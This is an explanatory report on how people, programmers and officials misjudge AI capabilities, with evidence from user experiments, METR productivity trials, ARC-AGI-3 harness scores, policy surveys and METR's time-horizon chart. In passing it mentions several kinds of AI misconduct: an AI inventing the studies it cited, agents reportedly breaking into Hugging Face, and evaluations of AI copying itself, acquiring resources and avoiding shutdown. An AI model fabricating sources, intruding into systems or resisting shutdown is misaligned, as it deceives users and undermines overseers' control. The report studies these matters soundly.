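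The researchers then paid 911 people to predict ChatGPT's answers as accurately as they could. On average, participants expected it to get 80% of the problems right, which was almost exactly correct. But they expected it to get about 90% of the easiest problems right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones. If a survey had asked only how good ChatGPT is at mathematics, the public would have appeared well informed.

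People also learned the wrong things from ChatGPT 3.5's answers. Their expectations rose more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one, and fell more when it failed an easy problem than a hard one. This is a sensible way to judge a student, since someone who can't do simple sums probably can't do algebra. But for ChatGPT 3.5, failing an easy problem was no worse a sign of its ability than any other failure.

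The same habit can discourage people from using a useful product. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. The answers were all equally useless, but one group saw mistakes that were more like those a person might make. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might make a humanlike mistake by explaining where in the car to install it, or a stranger one by recommending a brand of baby food. Of those who saw the more human mistakes, 49% chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger ones. Few people in either group then used it (3.3% and 1.3%). Parents had rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful, so the stranger mistakes led some people to underestimate it.

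These experiments used models that are now old, and nobody appears to have repeated them directly with newer ones. A current frontier model would probably get nearly all the school problems right, leaving no mismatch to find on that test. People still seem to generalise, though. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes users who formed one overall impression of an AI system and carried it from one task to unrelated ones. The paper notes that products such as ChatGPT encourage this by offering everything from grammar correction to travel planning in the same window.

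AI's abilities also remain uneven, or "jagged", as researchers call them. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), users still routinely get a correct answer to one question and a confident, wrong answer to a similar-looking one. A model with a high average score can therefore still be hard to use well.

More experience with AI may not correct these mistakes, because people partly see what they expect to see. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the logic of two short texts, one by a person and one by an AI. Around nine in ten could tell which was which, and their ratings of the AI text tended to match their existing opinion of AI's reasoning. Some of those who liked the AI text praised its use of research, although the AI had made up the studies it cited. The study used only one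 pair of texts, so it is weak evidence about AI writing in general.

### Does human-like language cause the overestimates?

Critics of AI coverage often argue that when journalists and companies write that a model "thinks", "understands" or "hallucinates", readers imagine a human mind and expect too much of the model. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim on 815 American adults between January and May 2026.

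Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and answered again. Some read about language models and others about the recommendation systems behind services such as Netflix. For each subject, the researchers prepared two versions of the articles with the same content but different wording. They wrote in one version that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning that AI could cause a catastrophe.

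The researchers looked at 13 outcomes, including whether people blamed the AI for accidents, whether they thought humans might lose control of it, and whether they expected it to match doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. When they combined the two subjects, the results for 12 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording had no effect, and the result for matching teachers was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven results favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one was weak evidence that the wording affected whether people expected AI to match teachers.

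The warnings had a much larger effect. People who read them took a more negative view of AI's impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The data on views of AI's impact fitted a change about 147,000 times better than no change. This matters for the main result because it shows that one reading session can change opinions and that the survey could detect the change. But the warnings had little or no effect on whether people expected AI to replace human workers.

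So the claim that human-like wording drives hype looks doubtful, at least for a single reading. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could build up over years of exposure. They also didn't fully test the critics' claim, because they asked mostly about risks, blame and the future, and never about what AI can do now. Someone who reads that a model "understands" contracts might trust it with a contract without changing their view on any of the 13 outcomes.

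Using an AI product that behaves like a person may influence people more than reading about one. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants repeatedly chose whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. The human was better at the easy problems and the AI at the hard ones, so the best policy was to use both. For 59 participants, the AI had a name and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For another 58, it was presented as a "black box". After 60 rounds, 34% of participants with the named AI chose it for every problem, compared with 15% of those with the black box.

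The difference is about 20 people against 9, so its exact size is very uncertain. But *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment with a consistent result, in which presenting language models as companions changed which mental abilities people believed they had. Together, the studies suggest that whether people think of an AI as someone they have a relationship with matters more than which verbs a reporter uses.

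### Experienced programmers misjudged their own speed

Some of the best evidence that experts misjudge AI comes from METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 programmers in the study had worked on large, well-known software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours on average. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models.

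| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmers believed it had taken 80. They predicted fairly accurately which tasks would take longer, with or without AI, so their mistake was specifically about how much AI helped. The economists and machine learning experts were less accurate than the programmers about this, even though they had read a detailed description of the study and METR had offered to pay them for accuracy.

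Screen recordings show that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, but also spent time writing instructions, waiting for the AI and checking what it produced. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken easier work for faster work, but METR found no clear evidence on how much this mattered.

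The size of the slowdown is uncertain because the study had so few participants. METR's 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers' misjudgment is more certain, because even if AI slowed them by only 2%, their belief would have been wrong by over 20 percentage points. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. These programmers knew their projects extremely well, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code, which left less room for AI to help. AI might have saved a lot of time on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

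The 2025 figure is also out of date. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 programmers, 10 of them from the original group. METR (2026) reports that the returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include the possibility that AI made no difference.

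METR doesn't trust these results, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without, because he might be randomly assigned to do them without it. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI would have saved the most time, and the true saving was probably larger than METR measured. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put people off. Other programmers ran several agents at once, which made their hours hard to count.

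METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but describes its follow-up data as "only very weak evidence" of how much. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects social media posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. The academic review *Vibe Coding* (2026) makes the opposite error, stating that the follow-up left the original group's estimate "essentially unchanged", when it had moved from 19% slower to 18% faster. Anyone who still cites the 2025 trial as evidence that AI slows programmers down is probably underestimating the current tools.

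The programmers in the second experiment may have refused to work without AI because it had become much faster, but their enthusiasm doesn't prove that. The first group also believed, mistakenly, that AI was saving them time. People seem to make the same mistake outside programming. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people doing everyday tasks, such as writing a thank-you note, with and without AI, and found that people overestimate the benefits on simple tasks.

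### Two scores for one model on the same day

Even professional testers see a model only through the software around it. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize published two correct scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games without instructions. The model scored 62.7% with one piece of software, the Standard harness, and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter.

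With the Standard harness, Astra was roughly like someone who forgets everything after each turn except what they wrote down. The Provider Adapter let it keep its earlier reasoning. TNW reports that on games Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort setting, the adapter cut the text Astra had to process by 49% and made it about 3.7 times as fast. Presumably Astra spent less time repeating earlier reasoning.

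OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%, meaning that the benchmark had become too easy to measure further progress. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model the organization had ever tested and said it had effectively reached human level on this benchmark. But the benchmark covers only one set of games, and the summary of ARC Prize's own report gives the 62.7% figure before the 99.9%.

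In the Japanese version of OpenAI's announcement, Kamradt's "we" has become "OpenAI", so he appears to call Astra the best model OpenAI has tested, measured against a human baseline OpenAI set. A Japanese reader could easily mistake an outside tester's judgment for the company's own.

Both scores were available on launch day. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) put the lower one first, and Willison listed the two side by side with their costs. The Standard score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the adapter score is better evidence of what Astra can do. Neither score measures how well Astra answers ordinary questions in ChatGPT.

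OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness began in July, when the company was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly on ARC-AGI-3. The model had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics and beaten the video game *Pokémon FireRed*, so OpenAI expected it to manage some simpler games. Vafa and colleagues studied this kind of inference. Sol's score tripled when OpenAI changed two settings and ran the test again, which showed that the inference was partly right.

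The age of the model matters as much as the harness. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that, earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the same benchmark and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Someone who tried those models on an unfamiliar game and concluded that AI was hopeless at such games would have been right at the time. By September, both of Astra's scores showed that this belief was badly out of date.

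## What legislators and officials believe, and what changes their minds

Legislators and officials use much the same AI products as everyone else and probably misjudge them in similar ways, but their mistakes can end up in laws and budgets. Their beliefs are also harder to study, because few senior officials answer pollsters and politicians choose their public statements with voters in mind.

### What national security practitioners expect

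The most detailed recent evidence comes from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, which surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87% of respondents had worked for the US government or still did, with a median of ten years' service. Respondents included former under secretaries, retired generals and senior staff of the National Security Council.

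The respondents expect AI to advance quickly. IST asked them when "AGI-like" systems would appear, meaning AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The median answer was 2032, and 80% expected such systems by 2035. The median answer for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, though twenty respondents said it would never come.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that these dates are close to professional forecasters' predictions, and cite two sources that do expect AGI fairly soon. But the median expert on the LEAP panel, also surveyed in spring 2026, put AGI at 2050, and an 18-year gap is too large to call agreement. LEAP defines AGI differently, but IST's definition is also demanding.

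IST also asked how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%. Some of this spread may come from different readings of the question. One respondent might have pictured an agent that ignores its instructions for an afternoon, and another a permanent loss of control over powerful systems.

The cybersecurity questions dealt more directly with what AI can do now. Among the 42 people who answered that section, 92% said AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82% said agents could match human experts on specific tasks.

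In the survey's full report, 33% of respondents said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of bioweapons development, and 37% said it would within two to three years. Another 12% thought this unlikely ever to happen. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security misstated the figures at the survey's launch. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes her as saying that 70% thought AI already increased the risk and 33% thought it would within two to three years, but 70% is the total for both answers.

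Only 25 people answered the section on chemical and biological weapons. Hopkins was surprised that they agreed so much more than the biologists she talks to, but with the correct figures, only about eight of them, a third, thought AI had already raised the risk. In the written comments, most accepted that AI can design pathogens, but many made the familiar objection that growing, storing and spreading them was still the hard part.

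### Who answered, and when

IST recruited respondents through professional networks and referrals. It invited 350 people and offered $150 for completing a survey designed to take 30 to 50 minutes, which 111 people finished. People who already considered AI important were probably more likely to be in those networks and to accept the invitation. Eighty-five percent of the respondents deal with the risks or opportunities of AI in their jobs.

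Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this bias. But in the foreword, IST's chief executive Philip Reiner and the retired general Jack Shanahan describe the sample size as "designed to ensure our audience was not overly biased". A larger sample from the same networks would have had the same bias. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also supported the survey, although IST says its supporters don't determine its conclusions.

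The survey opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed finance ministers, and closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. People who responded in May might well have answered differently in August.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) claimed more in its publicity than its data showed. At the launch, Tkeshelashvili said that respondents were "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years, but their median estimate of the likelihood was 33%. IST announced in its press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. That majority was about 34 people, which is 61% of the 56 who gave definite answers to both questions but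 less than a third of everyone surveyed. It includes the 16% who chose the same range for both, some of whom may have thought the risk was slightly below their limit.

The survey is therefore good evidence of what well-connected American specialists think, but weak evidence about officials in general.

### Local officials and members of Congress

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports an older survey of officials who had much less to do with AI. It covered elected officials from counties, cities and townships, 524 in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Over half (52%) said they didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% said they did.

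Large majorities of the officials expected AI to increase surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%) between 2025 and 2050, and 62% expected it to benefit American innovation. About a quarter said they didn't know how it would affect international conflicts. These forecasts about society are weak evidence of what the officials thought AI could do. An official might expect more surveillance because AI is very capable, or only because it makes mediocre surveillance cheap.

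Members of Congress are harder still to survey, so one independent analyst used AI to study their public statements. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for what each member had said about AI. GPT-4o then scored how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about human extinction and how much they focused on competition with China. By these scores, about 20 members, from both parties, took AGI seriously. The members most worried about extinction were mostly Democrats, and the most conservative members were more likely to talk about AI only as a contest with China.

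Claude found no substantial statements from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, so the method can't show what they believe. Members who did speak may have said what their voters or donors wanted to hear. Some of the scores are also generous. The evidence quoted for one representative on the list of about 20 is a statement that AI will probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which people can believe without expecting human-level AI. The analyst checked many of the quotations and some of the scores, and describes the scores as noisy.

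### Who informs Congress

Legislators learn about AI partly through hearings, and many of the witnesses come from companies. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach classified the witnesses by the interests they represented, then sorted short passages of testimony into themes, looking for ideas that industry witnesses put forward and senators shared.

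Leach identified three ideas: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead its development to protect American values. She argues that these ideas made strict regulation seem pointless or even unpatriotic.

In her best example, OpenAI's Sam Altman said at the first hearing that his company's tools might one day help to cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" and left out the caveat. Reporters likewise repeated Astra's score of 99.9% without mentioning the harness. The original claim was accurate in both cases, but people overestimated AI because a qualification was left out when the claim was repeated.

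Other examples are less convincing. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia, who said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally didn't testify until the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Some senators probably held these ideas before any witness spoke.

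Leach also says that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry, which is too strong. She counts ten of sixteen participants as industry, although elsewhere she counts 21 witnesses. Her appendix lists eight of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings as only from the tech industry. It lists two others, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both academic and industry, but Marcus is a well-known critic of AI companies and Bengio had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

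The study doesn't test whether the senators were wrong about AI, either. Leach starts from the view that AI models copy and predict without learning or knowing anything, and she treats most promises about them as hype. She cites Dick Durbin's remark that AI could turn a website idea sketched on a napkin into working code as an example of senators accepting such promises, but OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4 doing much the same thing two months before he said it.

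### The argument that officials overrate AI

At the EU's annual budget conference in May 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. "Now we expect this to happen already next year," she added, according to *Scientists call on the President of the European Commission*, an online post about the dispute over her claim.

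In November 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) published an open letter asking her to withdraw the statement. The letter had 73 signatories from Europe, the UK and North America, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later it had more than 200, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025).

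The signatories objected mainly to where the claim came from. According to ICCL, as reported by The National (2025), von der Leyen relied on statements by Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. In the letter, quoted in *AI a velka ocekavani 4* (2025), the signatories call these marketing statements "driven by profit-motive and ideology". They also argue that the Commission makes it harder for its own staff to assess AI suppliers' claims, just when it is supposed to be regulating those suppliers. They wanted her to seek impartial scientific evidence, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*.

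The Commission had already replied to Kris Shrishak of ICCL about the remark. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025) links to that reply, and ICCL's account of the sources is presumably based on it.

If that account is right, the criticism of the sources is fair, because chief executives who sell AI, or the chips it runs on, have an interest in making it sound close to human. The forecast could still be roughly right, but that is harder to judge because nobody said what would count as approaching human reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's games might meet a loose definition, but LEAP's experts had a much stricter standard in mind when they chose 2050.

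In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) argues more generally that politicians face problems without easy solutions, so they are drawn to companies that promise to solve them with technology, and that those companies need investors to believe the promise. As evidence that the promise is weak, he cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

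That survey doesn't quite support his title. The question was about whether scaling will work and didn't cover timing. A researcher who doubts that scaling will work may still expect a new method to succeed soon.

Salvaggio's better evidence is the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. At the start of the interview, AGI meant a system that does almost anything a person can do at a computer, but better. By the end, it meant any system that can replace people in "cognitively demanding jobs", a description that Salvaggio points out could fit a calculator. If the definition shifts this much, an official can accept a company's forecast without either side knowing exactly what they have agreed on.

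### The argument that they underrate it

Many of IST's respondents complained of the opposite problem, that the national security community's view of AI is out of date. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others said that the government runs months behind the technology and that colleagues are only now starting conversations that specialists had years ago.

Slow purchasing could help explain this. About a quarter of comments on what holds back military use of AI cited outdated procurement. If an agency takes a year to buy a product, its staff will judge AI by a model that is already a year old, much like the free ChatGPT users Karpathy described. Research can also go out of date quickly, as METR's 2025 trial of programmers did.

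This evidence is also limited because the respondents were mostly AI specialists giving opinions about their colleagues, and IST didn't ask the colleagues. Specialists in many fields think everyone else neglects their subject. Not all the respondents agreed. One said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future, and underestimate how hard it is to build into military equipment. Others complained that current models were too unreliable for national security work.

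Both kinds of mistake could come from a lack of independent testing. Several respondents said the government has no independent way to check how AI systems behave before it uses them. As Cybersecurity Dive reported, they also worried that relying on the industry's expertise would let companies shape the rules. Officials who can't test a system have to decide how far to trust the seller. They will overestimate the product if they trust the seller too much, and underestimate it if they have learned to discount everything the seller says, including true claims.

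### What gets their attention

Better information may not be enough if legislators don't read it. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance lab at Purdue University, tested what US state legislators respond to. Working with a nonpartisan think tank, they emailed each of the roughly 7,300 state legislators one of six messages, chosen at random.

Some emails told a story, such as that of the growing competition between the United States and China, or of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. Others offered neutral expert information with a fact sheet. Some of the emails emphasised economic and geopolitical issues, and others social and ethical ones. A control group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website.

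The researchers measured engagement by whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for a webinar about AI, or attended it. Stories raised engagement by 30% compared with the control message, and expert information did about as well. For example, if 10 in every 100 legislators had engaged with the control message, about 13 would have engaged with a story. The social and ethical messages worked as well as the economic ones, regardless of the legislator's party.

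Legislators were more likely to engage if their state hadn't yet passed laws on AI or if their legislature had more staff and resources. The legislatures with the least access to information were therefore harder to reach.

Schiff and Schiff describe the stories as "at least as persuasive as expert information", but they measured interest rather than persuasion. A legislator can click on a story without believing it, or believe a fact sheet's summary without opening the fact sheet. The experiment also can't show whether stories make beliefs more accurate. The story about Williams describes AI that fails, while one about competition with China probably makes AI seem powerful, so the two could shift a reader's beliefs in opposite directions.

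### What changes their minds

The clearest recorded change in officials' views came after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues found large differences between the two rounds of the local officials' survey, one held before the launch and one after.

| Local officials' view | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Same, Republicans only | 43% | 68% |
| Same, Democrats only | 75% | 84% |
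| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

ChatGPT is the most likely explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they can't rule out others. Politicians and journalists were also talking about AI much more, and officials may have been reacting to the coverage without having tried ChatGPT. Officials became more worried and more supportive of regulation, but this could follow from a better understanding of AI or from a year of alarming headlines, so it doesn't show that their beliefs became more accurate.

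Argument alone seems to change fewer minds, at least among people who have already thought about the subject. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in April and May 2023 that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The worried participants were experts, while most of the sceptical ones were superforecasters. They read new material and debated the other side with the help of a moderator. The median expert spent 31 hours on this and the median superforecaster 80, but neither group moved far towards the other. The journal version is Rosenberg (2025), *Belief updating in AI-risk debates: exploring the limits of adversarial collaboration*.

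The participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the biggest was whether METR or a similar organization would find evidence before 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said such evidence would make them more worried, and the experts said they would worry less if none was found. Weeks of debate had barely changed either group's views, but both expected to take an outside evaluator's findings seriously.

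The participants estimated, though, that even a good crux would close only a small part of the gap, since a test result from the 2020s leaves most of what could happen by 2100 uncertain. They were also predicting their own reactions, and people may find reasons to dismiss a result that goes against them. Superforecasters are probably more willing than most politicians to follow the evidence. A legislator who has promised voters to win the AI race with China, or to stop AI, has more to lose by changing position.

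## METR's time-horizon chart and how it was read

METR, the evaluator whose findings both sides of that debate expected to take seriously, is best known for a chart that plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled humans. Time horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to many hours in 2026. Investors, journalists and government advisers use the chart as a simple picture of how fast AI is improving, but many readers have misunderstood it.

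### From human timings to one number

Models score near the maximum on most benchmarks within a few years, and their scores on an old benchmark aren't comparable with scores on its replacement. To solve this, METR put every task on one scale, the time it takes a human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 automatically scored tasks. One that takes a human three seconds is to pick the shell script from four file names. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

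METR measured how long the tasks take people by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years' experience on average. They made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. METR calculated each task's length as the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives very slow ones less weight than an ordinary average would. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. METR's researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no human timings.

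Each model then attempted every task about eight times, and METR counted each attempt as a success or a failure. On tasks with a graded score, an attempt succeeded if it reached a threshold based on human performance.

The last step is to fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to each model's results. It assumes that

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task in human time, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The fitting program picks the *h* and *β* that best match the results. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. An equivalent version is easier to work with by hand:

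ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. With base-2 logarithms on the right, the left side falls by *β* each time the task doubles in length.

### A worked example

On the original tasks, METR gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. These two numbers determine the whole curve. There are 3.42 doublings between 27 and 289 minutes. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, so *β* is 1.39 ÷ 3.42, or about 0.41 per doubling.

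A 16-hour task is 1.73 doublings longer than one of 4 hours 49 minutes, where the odds of success are even. Each doubling lowers the log odds by about 0.4, so at 16 hours they are about −0.7, which is a 33% chance of success. A 99% chance means odds of 99 to 1, or log odds of 4.6. Reaching that means halving 4 hours 49 minutes about 11.3 times, which gives a task of about seven seconds.

| Length of task for a human | Predicted success, Claude Opus 4.5 |
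|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 52 hours | 20% |

In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the study's main authors explains that the data can't support a 99% horizon. The data therefore don't show that people can trust Opus 4.5 only with seven-second jobs. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no errors in them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would come out as zero.

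The 80% figure is also less reliable than it looks. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so if a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve can flatten and the 80% horizon can fall, even if the model is as good at short tasks as before. Because the curve is symmetrical, setting the 80% horizon at 27 minutes puts the 20% horizon at 52 hours, although the longest task took about 30 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizons of earlier models were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon was nearly eleven times shorter, and the shape of the curve may explain part of that difference.

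A logistic curve may not be the right shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 models with a more flexible curve and found that, between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less progress than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Opus 4.5's 27 minutes is near the top of this range, where a small change in the results could probably change it a lot.

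### How fast the line rises

METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means they double at a constant rate. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trusted this slope more than any single point. If the tasks suit AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the line stays about as steep. If all the horizons were ten times too long, or 3.3 doublings, a milestone the chart puts in 2028 would arrive about two years later.

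In January 2026 METR expanded the set to 228 tasks and released the results as Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) gives doubling times for three periods under both versions:

| Models released since | Original tasks | Expanded tasks | Yearly growth, expanded tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

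The expanded version shows faster recent growth because the estimates fell for old models and rose for new ones. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose 55%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It re-estimated only 14 models, so the 89-day figure depends on a handful of them. The top value in the first row uses the old results for the earliest models in both columns.

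The choice of period matters a lot for forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extended their trend and estimated that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. If the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026, the best horizon would reach 167 hours in early 2027 with a doubling time of 89 days, and in early 2028 with one of 196 days. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* interpreted the January release as showing growth of about ten times a year, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were already spending a large share of their computing power on reinforcement learning.

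People also mix up the doubling times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. The original figure was seven months, and four is closer to the rate since 2023.

### How the chart travelled

The chart spread on social media within days of its release in March 2025. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, complained that people were using it to predict that AI would do most messy hour-long mental work within a year. He praised the technical report's careful qualifications but said METR's blog and tweets had dropped them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, many readers took the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years, when it was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts.

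Newspapers simplified the chart further. Infobae's *La revolución de los modelos de lenguaje pone a prueba los límites* (2025) opened by saying that the capability of language models doubles every seven months, but did not specify which capability. It later reported warnings from Megan Kinniment of METR that the projections came from controlled tests and that businesses would need more reliable results.

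The finding reached governments in a more careful form. The International AI Safety Report, which has the backing of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, published an update in autumn 2025. In an article about the update, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) told policymakers that the best systems had gone from completing 40-minute tasks to completing tasks of over two hours between January and August. They specified that these were software and research tasks and that the success rate was 50%, and they attributed the finding to "one study", presumably METR's. *The Graph That Broke the Internet* (2026), an article on an AI news site, reports that the chart also circulated in boardroom presentations and policy briefings. That is plausible, but the site is a weak source.

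By 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, researchers and Wall Street investors were studying the chart for signs that the boom was speeding up or ending, and AI companies were competing for the highest point on it. The article suggests that it may be only a slight exaggeration to say the chart is holding up the world's stock markets. The exaggeration is probably larger than that, since investors can also see how much customers pay for AI. The viral essay "Something Big Is Happening" also cited the chart in February 2026.

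That same month, MIT Technology Review published Grace Huckins's article "This is the most misunderstood graph in AI". METR's Sydney Von Arx told Huckins that people were "reading too much into the graph" in several ways, according to Thompson, a journalist who compiled his own list of myths about the chart. Thompson came away expecting AI to be more chaotic than sceptics believe and to matter less for the economy than enthusiasts predict.

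### Common misreadings

A time horizon measures how long a task would take a person, though people often read it as how long an AI can work by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that hosts the chart, explains that agents are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. A model also can't get a long horizon by doing many short tasks in a row. METR counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could solve them at once. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

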